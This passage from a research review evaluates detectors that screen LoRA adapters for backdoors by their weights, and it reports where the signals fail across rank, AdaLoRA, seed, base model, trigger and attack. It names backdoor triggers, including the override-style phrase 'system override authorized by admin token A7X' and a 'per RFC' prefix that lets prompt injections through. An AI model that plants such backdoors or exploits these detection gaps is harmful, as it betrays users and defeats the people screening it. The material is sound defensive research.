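The signal still separates backdoored from clean adapters at both new ranks, but the threshold no longer works. With three adapters in each group, all the backdoored ones would rank highest by chance in 1 case out of 20 at a single rank, and in 1 out of 400 at both. The mean norms over all modules and over the MLP modules also separated the groups perfectly, even at rank 8, where the trigger worked only 53 per cent of the time.

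The threshold cannot be corrected with a formula. Scaling it by the square root of the rank, as the first-step calculation suggests, gives 0.744 at rank 8 and 1.488 at rank 32. The first value flags every benign adapter and the second misses every backdoored one, which reverses the errors of the unscaled threshold. Adding the omitted factor α/r has the same effect, assuming that α stayed at 16, because it doubles the rank-8 values and halves the rank-32 values. Lelle recommends reading the rank from the adapter's configuration file and applying a threshold measured on benign adapters of that rank.

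The pattern of growth also changes with rank. At rank 8, the MLP projections grew by 3.4 per cent on average and the attention projections by 1.4 per cent. At rank 32, both grew by about 1.9 per cent. The attention output projection grew more than two of the three MLP projections at rank 32, although Lelle describes the difference between attention and MLP as preserved at all three ranks. The ratio of attention norm to MLP norm had an AUROC of 0.992 at rank 16, 0.778 at rank 8 and 0.667 at rank 32. The last two figures come from nine pairs each, so the actual loss may be larger or smaller.

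Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues varied the rank at layer 21 in the sweep behind the fixed-layer detector. Their separability score was 0.61 at rank 8, 0.79 at rank 16 and 0.75 at rank 32, a smaller spread than they found between layers. The score measures how well the two groups separate at each rank, so the sweep provides evidence about the signal but not about whether a threshold set at one rank works at another. A benign rank-8 adapter could look concentrated to a detector calibrated at rank 16, because a perfectly even rank-8 spectrum has an entropy of only 2.08 nats, compared with a maximum of 2.77 at rank 16.

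The two classifiers trained on PADBench were tested more directly, on ranks left out of training. Pitzalis and colleagues trained Z-PEFT, their classifier of singular values for each attention head, on eight ranks and tested it on the ninth, leaving out each rank in turn. Sun and colleagues trained PEFTGuard on rank 256 alone and tested it on the other ranks.

| Test rank | Z-PEFT AUROC | PEFTGuard AUROC | PEFTGuard accuracy |
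|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 98.7% |
| 16 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 100% |
| 32 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 99.3% |
| 64 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 100% |
| 128 | 0.981 | 0.998 | 98.7% |
| 256 | 1.000 | Training rank | Training rank |
| 512 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 99.0% |
| 1,024 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 98.7% |
| 2,048 | 0.960 | 0.995 | 96.0% |

PEFTGuard's accuracy shows that its decision threshold carried over, as well as its ordering of adapters. Z-PEFT's features probably help it at high ranks, because a head in Llama-2-7B has 128 output rows and its block therefore has at most 128 singular values at any adapter rank. The possible range of entropy and concentration stops changing once the rank reaches 128.

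All the adapters in Z-PEFT's rank test share one dataset and the "Manchester United" trigger, so the test doesn't show how well the detector handles a new rank combined with other changes. Pitzalis and colleagues also trained Z-PEFT on a mixture of datasets, attacks and adapter methods, leaving out the rank-256 adapters with this trigger. Its AUROC on those adapters was 0.887, compared with 0.9999 in the table's test, which suggests that the combination matters. The AUROC may have been lower because a single linear rule had to fit all the different groups in the mixture.

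### Adapter methods that keep the LoRA form

PADBench contains standard LoRA adapters and four variants. Pitzalis and colleagues left out one method at a time, while Sun and colleagues trained PEFTGuard only on standard LoRA adapters.

| Method tested | Z-PEFT AUROC, method left out | PEFTGuard AUROC, trained on LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.996 | Training method |
| QLoRA | 0.992 | 1.000 |
| LoRA+ | 1.000 | 1.000 |
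| DoRA | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| AdaLoRA | 0.263 | 0.000 |

LoRA+, which trains B faster than A, is the closest either study comes to testing a different learning rate. The success on this one recipe is encouraging, but it doesn't show what happens when A and B both learn faster or slower.

DoRA also trains the length of each weight column, so BA is only part of the change to the weights. A detector that uses only BA would miss anything stored in the lengths. The DoRA backdoors in PADBench evidently left enough of a signature in BA to be detected, but that may not hold for every DoRA adapter.

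### Why AdaLoRA might reverse the order

AdaLoRA writes its update as

ΔW = PΛQ

AdaLoRA writes the weight update as PΛQ, where the columns of P and the rows of Q act as singular directions and the diagonal matrix Λ holds trainable singular values. In ordinary LoRA, the singular values are a by-product of training B and A. AdaLoRA uses them to measure importance, so it can remove weak directions from one module and allow more in another. Its training therefore changes the shape of the spectrum directly, as well as through what the adapter learns.

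An AUROC of 0.263 means that Z-PEFT usually ranked benign AdaLoRA adapters above backdoored ones. The ranking can reverse like this only if the difference between benign and backdoored adapters changes sign in the features that most affect the score. Z-PEFT's score is a weighted sum of features, so if AdaLoRA shifted every adapter's features by the same amount, the ranking would not change.

Rank allocation could produce such a reversal. In the earlier example, a rank-4 module has the spectrum (5, 4, 3, 2) in a benign adapter and (8, 5, 4, 3) in a backdoored one. AdaLoRA could keep only two of the module's directions for the benign adapter but all four for the backdoored one, if that adapter has more to learn in this module.

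| Adapter | Spectrum | Energy concentration | Stable rank | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, benign | (5, 4, 3, 2) | 0.357 | 2.16 | 1.33 |
| LoRA, backdoored | (8, 5, 4, 3) | 0.400 | 1.78 | 1.32 |
| AdaLoRA, benign | (5, 4) | 0.556 | 1.64 | 0.69 |
| AdaLoRA, backdoored | (8, 5, 4, 3) | 0.400 | 1.78 | 1.32 |

On all three measures, the backdoored update is more concentrated than the benign one with LoRA but less concentrated with AdaLoRA. A rule learned from the LoRA pair would therefore rank the AdaLoRA pair in the wrong order.

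This example shows that a reversal is possible, but it does not establish that it happened this way. Both research groups suggest that AdaLoRA's changing rank is responsible, but neither reports an experiment that isolates it. Z-PEFT's heavy reliance on stable rank when its training set included AdaLoRA adapters is consistent with this explanation. Training AdaLoRA adapters with rank allocation switched off would test it directly. If the reversal persisted, the cause would lie elsewhere, perhaps in how AdaLoRA learns the singular values or in the weakness of these backdoors.

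PEFTGuard's AUROC of 0.000 is more extreme, because every benign AdaLoRA adapter ranked above every backdoored one. Reversing the scores would separate the groups perfectly, but someone would need labelled AdaLoRA adapters to know that the scores had to be reversed. PEFTGuard's accuracy was 50 per cent, which on an evenly divided test set means that it classified every AdaLoRA adapter the same way. Changing the threshold alone could only lower that accuracy. Both detectors reached an AUROC of 1.000 on AdaLoRA when they were trained on AdaLoRA adapters, so the remedy is to train on new labelled examples, including backdoored ones.

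### Learning rate and rescaled norms

Khilar found that changing the learning rate caused false alarms in full fine-tunes. Khilar's test gives each token a standardised score for how strongly the weight change acts on it, and flags a model if its highest score exceeds the highest among held-out clean models. Two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, exceeded this threshold by 5% and 6%.

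A smaller weight change can produce a higher score, probably because the test subtracts a clean reference model's weights from the suspect's. Fine-tunes of the same base model share much of their weight change, and this shared part mostly cancels when both models come from the same recipe. If the suspect's change is only 0.3 times as large as the reference's, subtraction leaves about 70 per cent of the shared part, whereas no such remainder is left when clean models are compared with each other.

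Khilar then scaled each model's weight change to the median norm of the clean fine-tunes before subtracting. After this rescaling, none of the six clean models crossed the threshold, and the test still detected every backdoored model in a run of 50 suspects. Rescaling reduced the score of one model trained at twice the usual learning rate from 23 times the threshold to 11 times.

Finding the trigger did not need this correction. Khilar's final method identified a trigger token in both backdoored models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate and in both trained at twice the usual rate. An earlier version, which ignored matrices whose norm was too far below the clean median, failed on both quarter-rate models because it discarded every matrix, even though the weights still contained a trace of the trigger.

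Rescaling cost Khilar nothing because the method depends on which tokens a weight change amplifies, and multiplying the whole change by a constant doesn't alter that. It would cost a norm-based detector much more. Suppose that a screener rescales each update in an adapter to a fixed norm m:

ΔW′ = (m / ‖ΔW‖_F) ΔW

Every adapter's update to a given module then has the same Frobenius norm, so the standard deviation of the norms is the same for all adapters, and is zero if m is the same for all modules. The mean norm and the attention-to-MLP ratio also become constants, which removes all of Lelle's strongest statistics. The best one left would be the average entropy of the MLP modules, with an AUROC of 0.917 at rank 16.

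The fixed-layer detector would lose much less, because norms were among its weakest statistics and energy concentration, entropy and kurtosis don't depend on scale. After rescaling, its largest singular value would equal m divided by the square root of the stable rank, making it another measure of concentration.

A milder correction divides the whole adapter by its average norm, which removes a uniform change of scale but keeps the differences between modules. In Lelle's main collection, the standard deviation divided by the average norm rose by about 2.7 per cent, so more than half of the effect would remain. Lelle does not report how much this ratio varies among benign adapters, so it is unclear whether the ratio would still separate the groups. The correction would account for the learning rate only if a higher rate enlarged all the updates by about the same factor.

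Rank is easier to handle than learning rate or number of steps because a screener can read it from the file and train benign adapters to match. The weights don't directly reveal the other two settings, and the adapter's configuration file doesn't normally record them. A threshold that could in principle be corrected for these settings may therefore be hard to correct for a downloaded adapter.

### Settings the studies did not vary

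None of these studies trained backdoored low-rank adapters at several overall learning rates while keeping everything else the same. Lelle lists training duration and the choice of target modules among the settings left unvaried. The experiments at ranks 8 and 32 used only 25 poisoned examples, so they don't show whether the norm signal survives at those ranks when the poisoning is lighter. Lelle also did not vary α independently of rank, which would show how much of the change in size comes from scaling alone.

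In PADBench, the AdaLoRA and LoRA+ adapters all have rank 8, and the DoRA and QLoRA adapters all have rank 256. The successful transfer to DoRA and QLoRA has therefore been shown only at rank 256, and the reversal on AdaLoRA could be milder or worse at a rank higher than 8.

A better collection would randomise the rank, learning rate, number of steps and method for each adapter, independently of whether it has a backdoor, much as Africa and colleagues randomised the recipes of their image adapters. Researchers could then test a detector on adapters whose recipes were absent from its training set, measuring whether it still ranks backdoored adapters above benign ones and how many benign adapters it flags at its original threshold.

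## Whether the signature survives a new seed, base model, trigger or attack

Someone who downloads an adapter can read its rank and base model from the configuration file, but not its random seed, its trigger or how its maker installed the backdoor. When researchers changed the seed, the base model or the attack, most weight-based detectors lost accuracy, and some did no better than chance.

### The random seed at 7 billion parameters

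Lelle repeated the prompt-injection experiment on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a larger relative of the original 1.5B model, with the same data, trigger, rank and number of training steps. The new collection has 4 benign adapters and 19 backdoored ones. Fifteen of the backdoored adapters cover five poisoning levels, from 3 to 15 examples, with three seeds each (1, 2 and 42). The other four use 20 to 50 poisoned examples and seed 42.

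The standard deviation of the norms across modules separated backdoored from benign adapters perfectly at 1.5B, but its AUROC at 7B was 0.645. None of the statistics that Lelle tested at 7B exceeded 0.70. The best was the mean norm of the MLP modules, which caught 9 of the 19 backdoored adapters at a threshold that flagged no benign ones. With 4 benign and 19 backdoored adapters, chance alone moves an AUROC by about 0.16, so even the best score is hard to tell from 0.5.

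The drop follows from the size of the backdoor's effect relative to the variation among benign adapters:

| Standard deviation of norms (× 10⁻⁶) | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift in backdoored adapters | 4.6 | 0.53 |
| Standard deviation among benign adapters | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Shift divided by benign variation | 4.2 | 0.25 |
| AUROC expected from that ratio | 0.998 | 0.57 |
| Measured AUROC | 1.000 | 0.645 |

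The expected AUROC comes from the earlier formula Φ(d/√2), where d is the ratio in the third row. This ratio is about 16 times smaller at 7B because the shift is nearly nine times smaller and the benign variation is about twice as large.

Most of the variation at 7B comes from the seed:

| Seed | Range of the statistic (× 10⁻⁶) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 57.3–60.0 |
| 2 | 61.4–63.8 |
| 42 | 62.3–64.2 |

The statistic's ranges for seeds 1 and 2 don't overlap, although each covers runs with anywhere from zero to 15 poisoned examples. Changing the poisoning level with the seed fixed moved the statistic by at most 2.7, while changing the seed at one poisoning level moved it by up to 6.4. Lelle attributes the seed's effect to the adapter's random starting values, but the seed also sets the order of the training data, which could be responsible instead.

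Even the small shift of 0.53 may not come from the backdoor. The 15 backdoored adapters with evenly distributed seeds average 61.4, almost the same as the benign average of 61.3. The four with seed 42 average 63.6, but that seed tends to give high values anyway. These four adapters also had the heaviest poisoning, so it is unclear whether the seed or the poisoning raised their average.

Lelle suggests measuring each adapter against an average of benign adapters trained with several seeds. Subtracting one average from a single statistic would lower every score by the same amount and leave the AUROC unchanged. The correction could help only if it subtracted a separate baseline from each module before combining the modules. Comparing each adapter with a benign one trained with the same seed might work better. The seed-42 adapter trained with 50 poisoned examples scored 64.2, at least 1.0 above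 the benign adapter with that seed. But a screener who doesn't know a downloaded adapter's seed can't train a matching benign one.

The backdoors were not weaker at 7B, although their signal was. Ten poisoned examples gave an average attack success of 85 per cent at 7B, compared with 2 per cent for the single adapter at 1.5B. Lelle suggests that the larger model starts closer to the classification task, so training has to move its weights less. The statistic is about 40 per cent smaller at 7B, which fits this suggestion (Lelle gives the reduction as 60 per cent, but that is roughly the share that remains). The suggestion doesn't explain why the backdoor's shift shrank much more than the statistic. According to the earlier bound on reversing a learned answer, a backdoor needs less norm when the model's internal vectors for triggered and plain prompts are further apart. A larger model may separate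 them more, but Lelle did not measure this.

### Weight signals in other large models

Research on whole models also suggests that weight signals weaken with size. *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code* (2024) looked for a difference between the weights for the attacker's chosen class and those for other classes, a method that had worked on image classifiers, but found none in backdoored code models. The paper suggests two explanations. The backdoor's effect may be spread over many more weights than in the image networks, and triggers such as dead code, which has no effect on a program's result, may need only small weight changes. If the second explanation is right, a larger model with a more conspicuous trigger might still show the signature.

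The US TrojAI programme also found that weight analysis weakens as models grow. Reese and colleagues describe trigger inversion, which searches for an input that activates the backdoor, as arguably the most successful approach, especially on the larger models of the later rounds. They also found that techniques developed for one field, such as image recognition, often failed in another, such as language. NIST, the US standards institute that generated the programme's data, describes a 2024 round of Llama 2 models refined with fine-tuning and LoRA on its *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* page. But the programme's overall conclusion covers many kinds of network and doesn't isolate the effect of analysing the update alone.

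A larger base model does not by itself remove the signature from adapters. Z-PEFT reached an AUROC of 0.998 on adapters for Llama-2-13B, which is nearly twice the size of the model on which Lelle's statistics failed. Z-PEFT used hundreds of labelled adapters and measured every attention head separately, whereas each of Lelle's statistics reduces a whole adapter to one number. The adapters also differed in rank, task and poisoning rate, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference in results comes from the detector.

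### A different norm statistic on Llama

Lelle also trained three benign and three backdoored adapters for Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from a different family. The backdoored adapters used 25 poisoned examples, and both groups used the same three seeds. The table compares the main statistics across the three base models.

| Statistic | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B | Llama 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of norms, all modules | 1.000 | 0.645 | 0.556 |
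| Mean norm, all modules | 0.983 | 0.684 | 1.000 |
| Mean norm, MLP modules | 0.992 | 0.697 | 1.000 |
| Mean norm, attention modules | 0.900 | 0.605 | 1.000 |
| Mean B-to-A ratio | 0.867 | 0.658 | 1.000 |
| Attention-to-MLP norm ratio | 0.992 | 0.526 | 0.778 |
| Mean spectral entropy, MLP modules | 0.917 | 0.658 | 0.778 |

The best statistic for Qwen 1.5B barely distinguished backdoored from benign updates on Llama, while the mean norms separated them perfectly. However, the lowest overall mean norm among the backdoored updates was only 1.1 per cent above the highest among the benign ones. As with the small sets at ranks 8 and 32, chance alone would separate the groups this way in 1 case out of 20. Together, the four perfect scores are little more evidence than one would be, because they all reflect the larger size of the backdoored updates.

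A screener can set a threshold using only benign adapters for the new base model, but needs backdoored examples to choose between the mean and the standard deviation. The mean norm of the MLP modules would have been the safest choice, with AUROCs of 0.992 and 1.000 on the two small models, but it also failed at 7B.

Lelle suggests that the change may come from differences in what each model learned from the same trigger phrase, "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". Qwen 1.5B responded mainly to the token "RFC". In the two Llama adapters with strong backdoors, almost any prefix beginning with "per" worked, including the nonsense phrase "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", which let through 85 to 90 per cent of injections. Lelle suggests that a narrow trigger feature adds norm in a few modules, which raises the standard deviation, while a broad one raises norms evenly, which raises the mean. The Llama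 figures don't fit an even rise very well, because the MLP gate projections grew while the down projections shrank.

### Model family in the fixed-layer study

When Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested statistics one at a time, the most useful one differed between their three model families:

| Statistic | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy concentration | 0.832 | 0.800 | 0.750 |
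| Spectral entropy | 0.820 | 0.748 | 0.823 |
| Kurtosis of the entries | 0.831 | 0.979 | 0.786 |

They do not report testing a detector from one family on another. The spectral profiles suggest such a detector would do badly, since their average cosine similarity was 0.322 within a family and −0.154 across families.

That result could mean that the families differ only in their typical values, in which case a screener could subtract the average of the new family's benign adapters and keep the old rule. It could also mean that the backdoor moves a statistic in opposite directions in two families, which the scores in the table would hide. The old rule would then give the wrong answer even after this correction. Across families, adapters of the same type were slightly more alike than adapters of different types, so part of the backdoor's effect may be common to all three families. Subtracting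 the family averages and then testing across families would show whether that part is large enough to use.

The learned classifiers have a more basic problem, because their inputs change size with the model. Sun and colleagues need a new PEFTGuard classifier whenever the dimensions of the weight matrices change. They tried shrinking adapters for different models to a common size. Detection stayed strong on the models used in training, but they leave open whether this works on models not seen in training. Z-PEFT has a fixed set of features for each layer and attention head, so its input length also depends on the base model. Its high scores on five models come from tests on familiar configurations.

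Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, ran the same set of attacks on several models and found that success depended strongly on the model and did not rise steadily with size. One method for carrying a backdoor from one language to another had worked almost perfectly on larger models but failed completely on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. Detection scores may therefore differ between two base models partly because the attack worked better on one of them.

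### A second trigger, measured only by behaviour

Lelle trained six more adapters for Qwen 1.5B, three benign and three with a backdoor that responds to "system override authorized by admin token A7X". With 25 poisoned examples, the backdoored adapters let through 79 per cent of triggered injections on average, compared with 100 per cent for the original trigger. Lelle reports no weight statistics for these adapters, so it is unknown whether the norm signal survives even this change of trigger phrase on the same base model.

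These adapters would be particularly useful for testing the weight signal. Lelle's behavioural detector tries a list of prefixes and measures how far the most effective one stands out from the average. When no prefix on the list resembled the admin phrase, the benign adapter scored 0.029 and the backdoored ones 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031. A screener who didn't know the trigger would then have to rely on the weights. The adapters could also test Lelle's explanation of the Llama result, because this backdoor responded only to close variants of its phrase, which should raise the standard deviation of the norms.

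The fixed-layer benchmark uses the same two triggers, the token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:", in both its calibration and test adapters. Its perfect scores therefore do not show whether a detector trained on one trigger would catch the other.

### Training on one attack and testing on another

PADBench allows a more direct test because it has four groups of news adapters, each with a different kind of trigger. Pitzalis and colleagues trained Z-PEFT on one group at a time and tested it on the other three. The table shows Z-PEFT's AUROC first, then PEFTGuard's from the same kind of test by Sun and colleagues.

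| Trained on | Tested on InsertSent | Tested on RIPPLES | Tested on Syntactic | Tested on StyleBkd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InsertSent (fixed sentence) | – | 0.829 / 0.851 | 0.917 / 0.892 | 0.882 / 0.965 |
| RIPPLES (rare word) | 0.903 / 0.670 | – | 0.776 / 0.722 | 0.894 / 0.662 |
| Syntactic (grammatical structure) | 0.880 / 0.845 | 0.601 / 0.828 | – | 0.959 / 0.986 |
| StyleBkd (biblical style) | 0.952 / 0.718 | 0.872 / 0.795 | 0.996 / 0.849 | – |

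Z-PEFT averages 0.87 and PEFTGuard averages 0.82. Pitzalis and colleagues appear to have printed PEFTGuard's figures with the training and test attacks swapped, so some of their side-by-side comparisons are between results for opposite transfer directions. The table corrects this. The swap doesn't change the averages, and Z-PEFT scores higher on 8 of the 12 pairs either way.

Z-PEFT and PEFTGuard both transfer well from Syntactic to StyleBkd, two attacks whose triggers are properties of the whole text. Z-PEFT transfers badly from Syntactic to RIPPLES, whose trigger is a single word. This suggests that similar triggers leave similar signatures. But PEFTGuard transfers fairly well from Syntactic to RIPPLES, so the similarity depends partly on what the detector measures.

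PEFTGuard could have a good AUROC on a new attack even when its threshold did not carry over. Its accuracy was between 50 and 64 per cent on 11 of the 12 pairs. After training on InsertSent, it ranked StyleBkd adapters with an AUROC of 0.965 but classified only 64 per cent of them correctly. Choosing a better threshold would require labelled examples of the new attack, or at least suitable benign adapters.

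### Training on several attacks

Training on three attacks and testing on the fourth gave higher scores:

| Attack left out | Z-PEFT | PEFTGuard, 24-hour limit | PEFTGuard, improved training | Fixed-layer detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InsertSent | 0.949 | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.366 |
| RIPPLES | 0.926 | 0.822 | 0.946 | 0.445 |
| Syntactic | 0.910 | 0.850 | 0.993 | 0.460 |
| StyleBkd | 0.989 | 0.884 | 0.989 | 0.602 |
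| Average | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.47 |

Pitzalis and colleagues compare Z-PEFT only with the version of PEFTGuard that they stopped after 24 hours. Sun and colleagues had already published better results on the same four attacks. They used contrastive learning, which trains the network to give similar internal representations to adapters with the same label, and then averaged the weights of three trained classifiers. The two groups may have divided the adapters differently, so the gap between 0.94 and 0.96 means little.

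All four attacks use the same payload, the word "World", and the same dataset of news items. Leaving out one attack therefore tests whether a detector recognises a new kind of trigger when the payload and task are familiar. Part of the detector's success could come from recognising changes that make Llama-2-7B answer "World" more often, which would not help it detect a backdoor with a different payload.

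Z-PEFT scored much lower on a harder test, with an AUROC of 0.635. Pitzalis and colleagues trained it on adapters from several datasets, left out the instruction adapters that produce toxic text after the word "SolidGoldMagikarp", and tested it on those. The training set still included adapters with the same kind of payload but a different trigger, a sentence containing "Manchester United".

Suppose that the scores for benign and backdoored adapters follow normal distributions with equal spread, and that a screener accepts false alarms on 5 per cent of benign adapters. An AUROC of 0.94 then corresponds to catching about 70 per cent of backdoored adapters, 0.87 to about half, and 0.635 to about 12 per cent. The same detector scored 1.000 on the "SolidGoldMagikarp" adapters when its training set included some of them, so their weights contain a usable signal that the detector had not learned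 from the other backdoors.

Published weight-based detectors mostly assume a trainer who is unaware of them, and researchers have reported deliberate evasion.

### The fixed-layer detector on PADBench

The fixed-layer detector averaged 0.48 when Pitzalis and colleagues trained it on one news attack and tested it on another. Poor transfer was not its only problem, since it also did poorly on the attacks it was trained on. Its score depended almost entirely on the test attack. It scored 0.60 to 0.64 on StyleBkd and about 0.45 on RIPPLES, with little difference between training sets. A detector that had learned a real mark of RIPPLES backdoors should have scored well above 0.5 on new RIPPLES adapters.

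Pitzalis and colleagues tested only the first version of the detector, which uses five numbers. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues designed the method for single-layer adapters, but a typical PADBench adapter for Llama-2-7B has 64 updates, only two of which are at layer 21. The failure is therefore evidence against reading five numbers from one layer, but only weak evidence against concentration as a signal, because Z-PEFT relies heavily on concentration and works on the same files.

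### Weak backdoors and low poisoning rates

The later fixed-layer detector made no errors, even on lightly poisoned adapters. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues report a gap of 0.50 to 0.78 between benign and backdoored scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. They don't report how often the triggers worked at each poisoning rate, so it is uncertain whether the detector was recognising weak but working backdoors.

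The results for Lelle's 7B adapters are less favourable, because the backdoor became effective long before the norm statistic moved. Each row is an average over several seeds, except the last, which comes from a single adapter.

| Poisoned examples | Poisoning rate | Triggered injections let through | Standard deviation of norms (× 10⁻⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 61.3 |
| 3 | 0.5% | 6% | 60.6 |
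| 5 | 0.9% | 26% | 61.3 |
| 7 | 1.3% | 66% | 61.3 |
| 10 | 1.8% | 85% | 62.4 |
| 15 | 2.7% | 96% | 61.3 |
| 50 | 8.4% | 100% | 64.2 |

In the larger model, at a rate of 1.3 per cent, two thirds of triggered injections succeeded, but the statistic was the same as for benign adapters and so failed to reveal the backdoor. In the smaller 1.5B model, adapters with 3 to 10 poisoned examples exceeded the benign threshold although their triggers did nothing.
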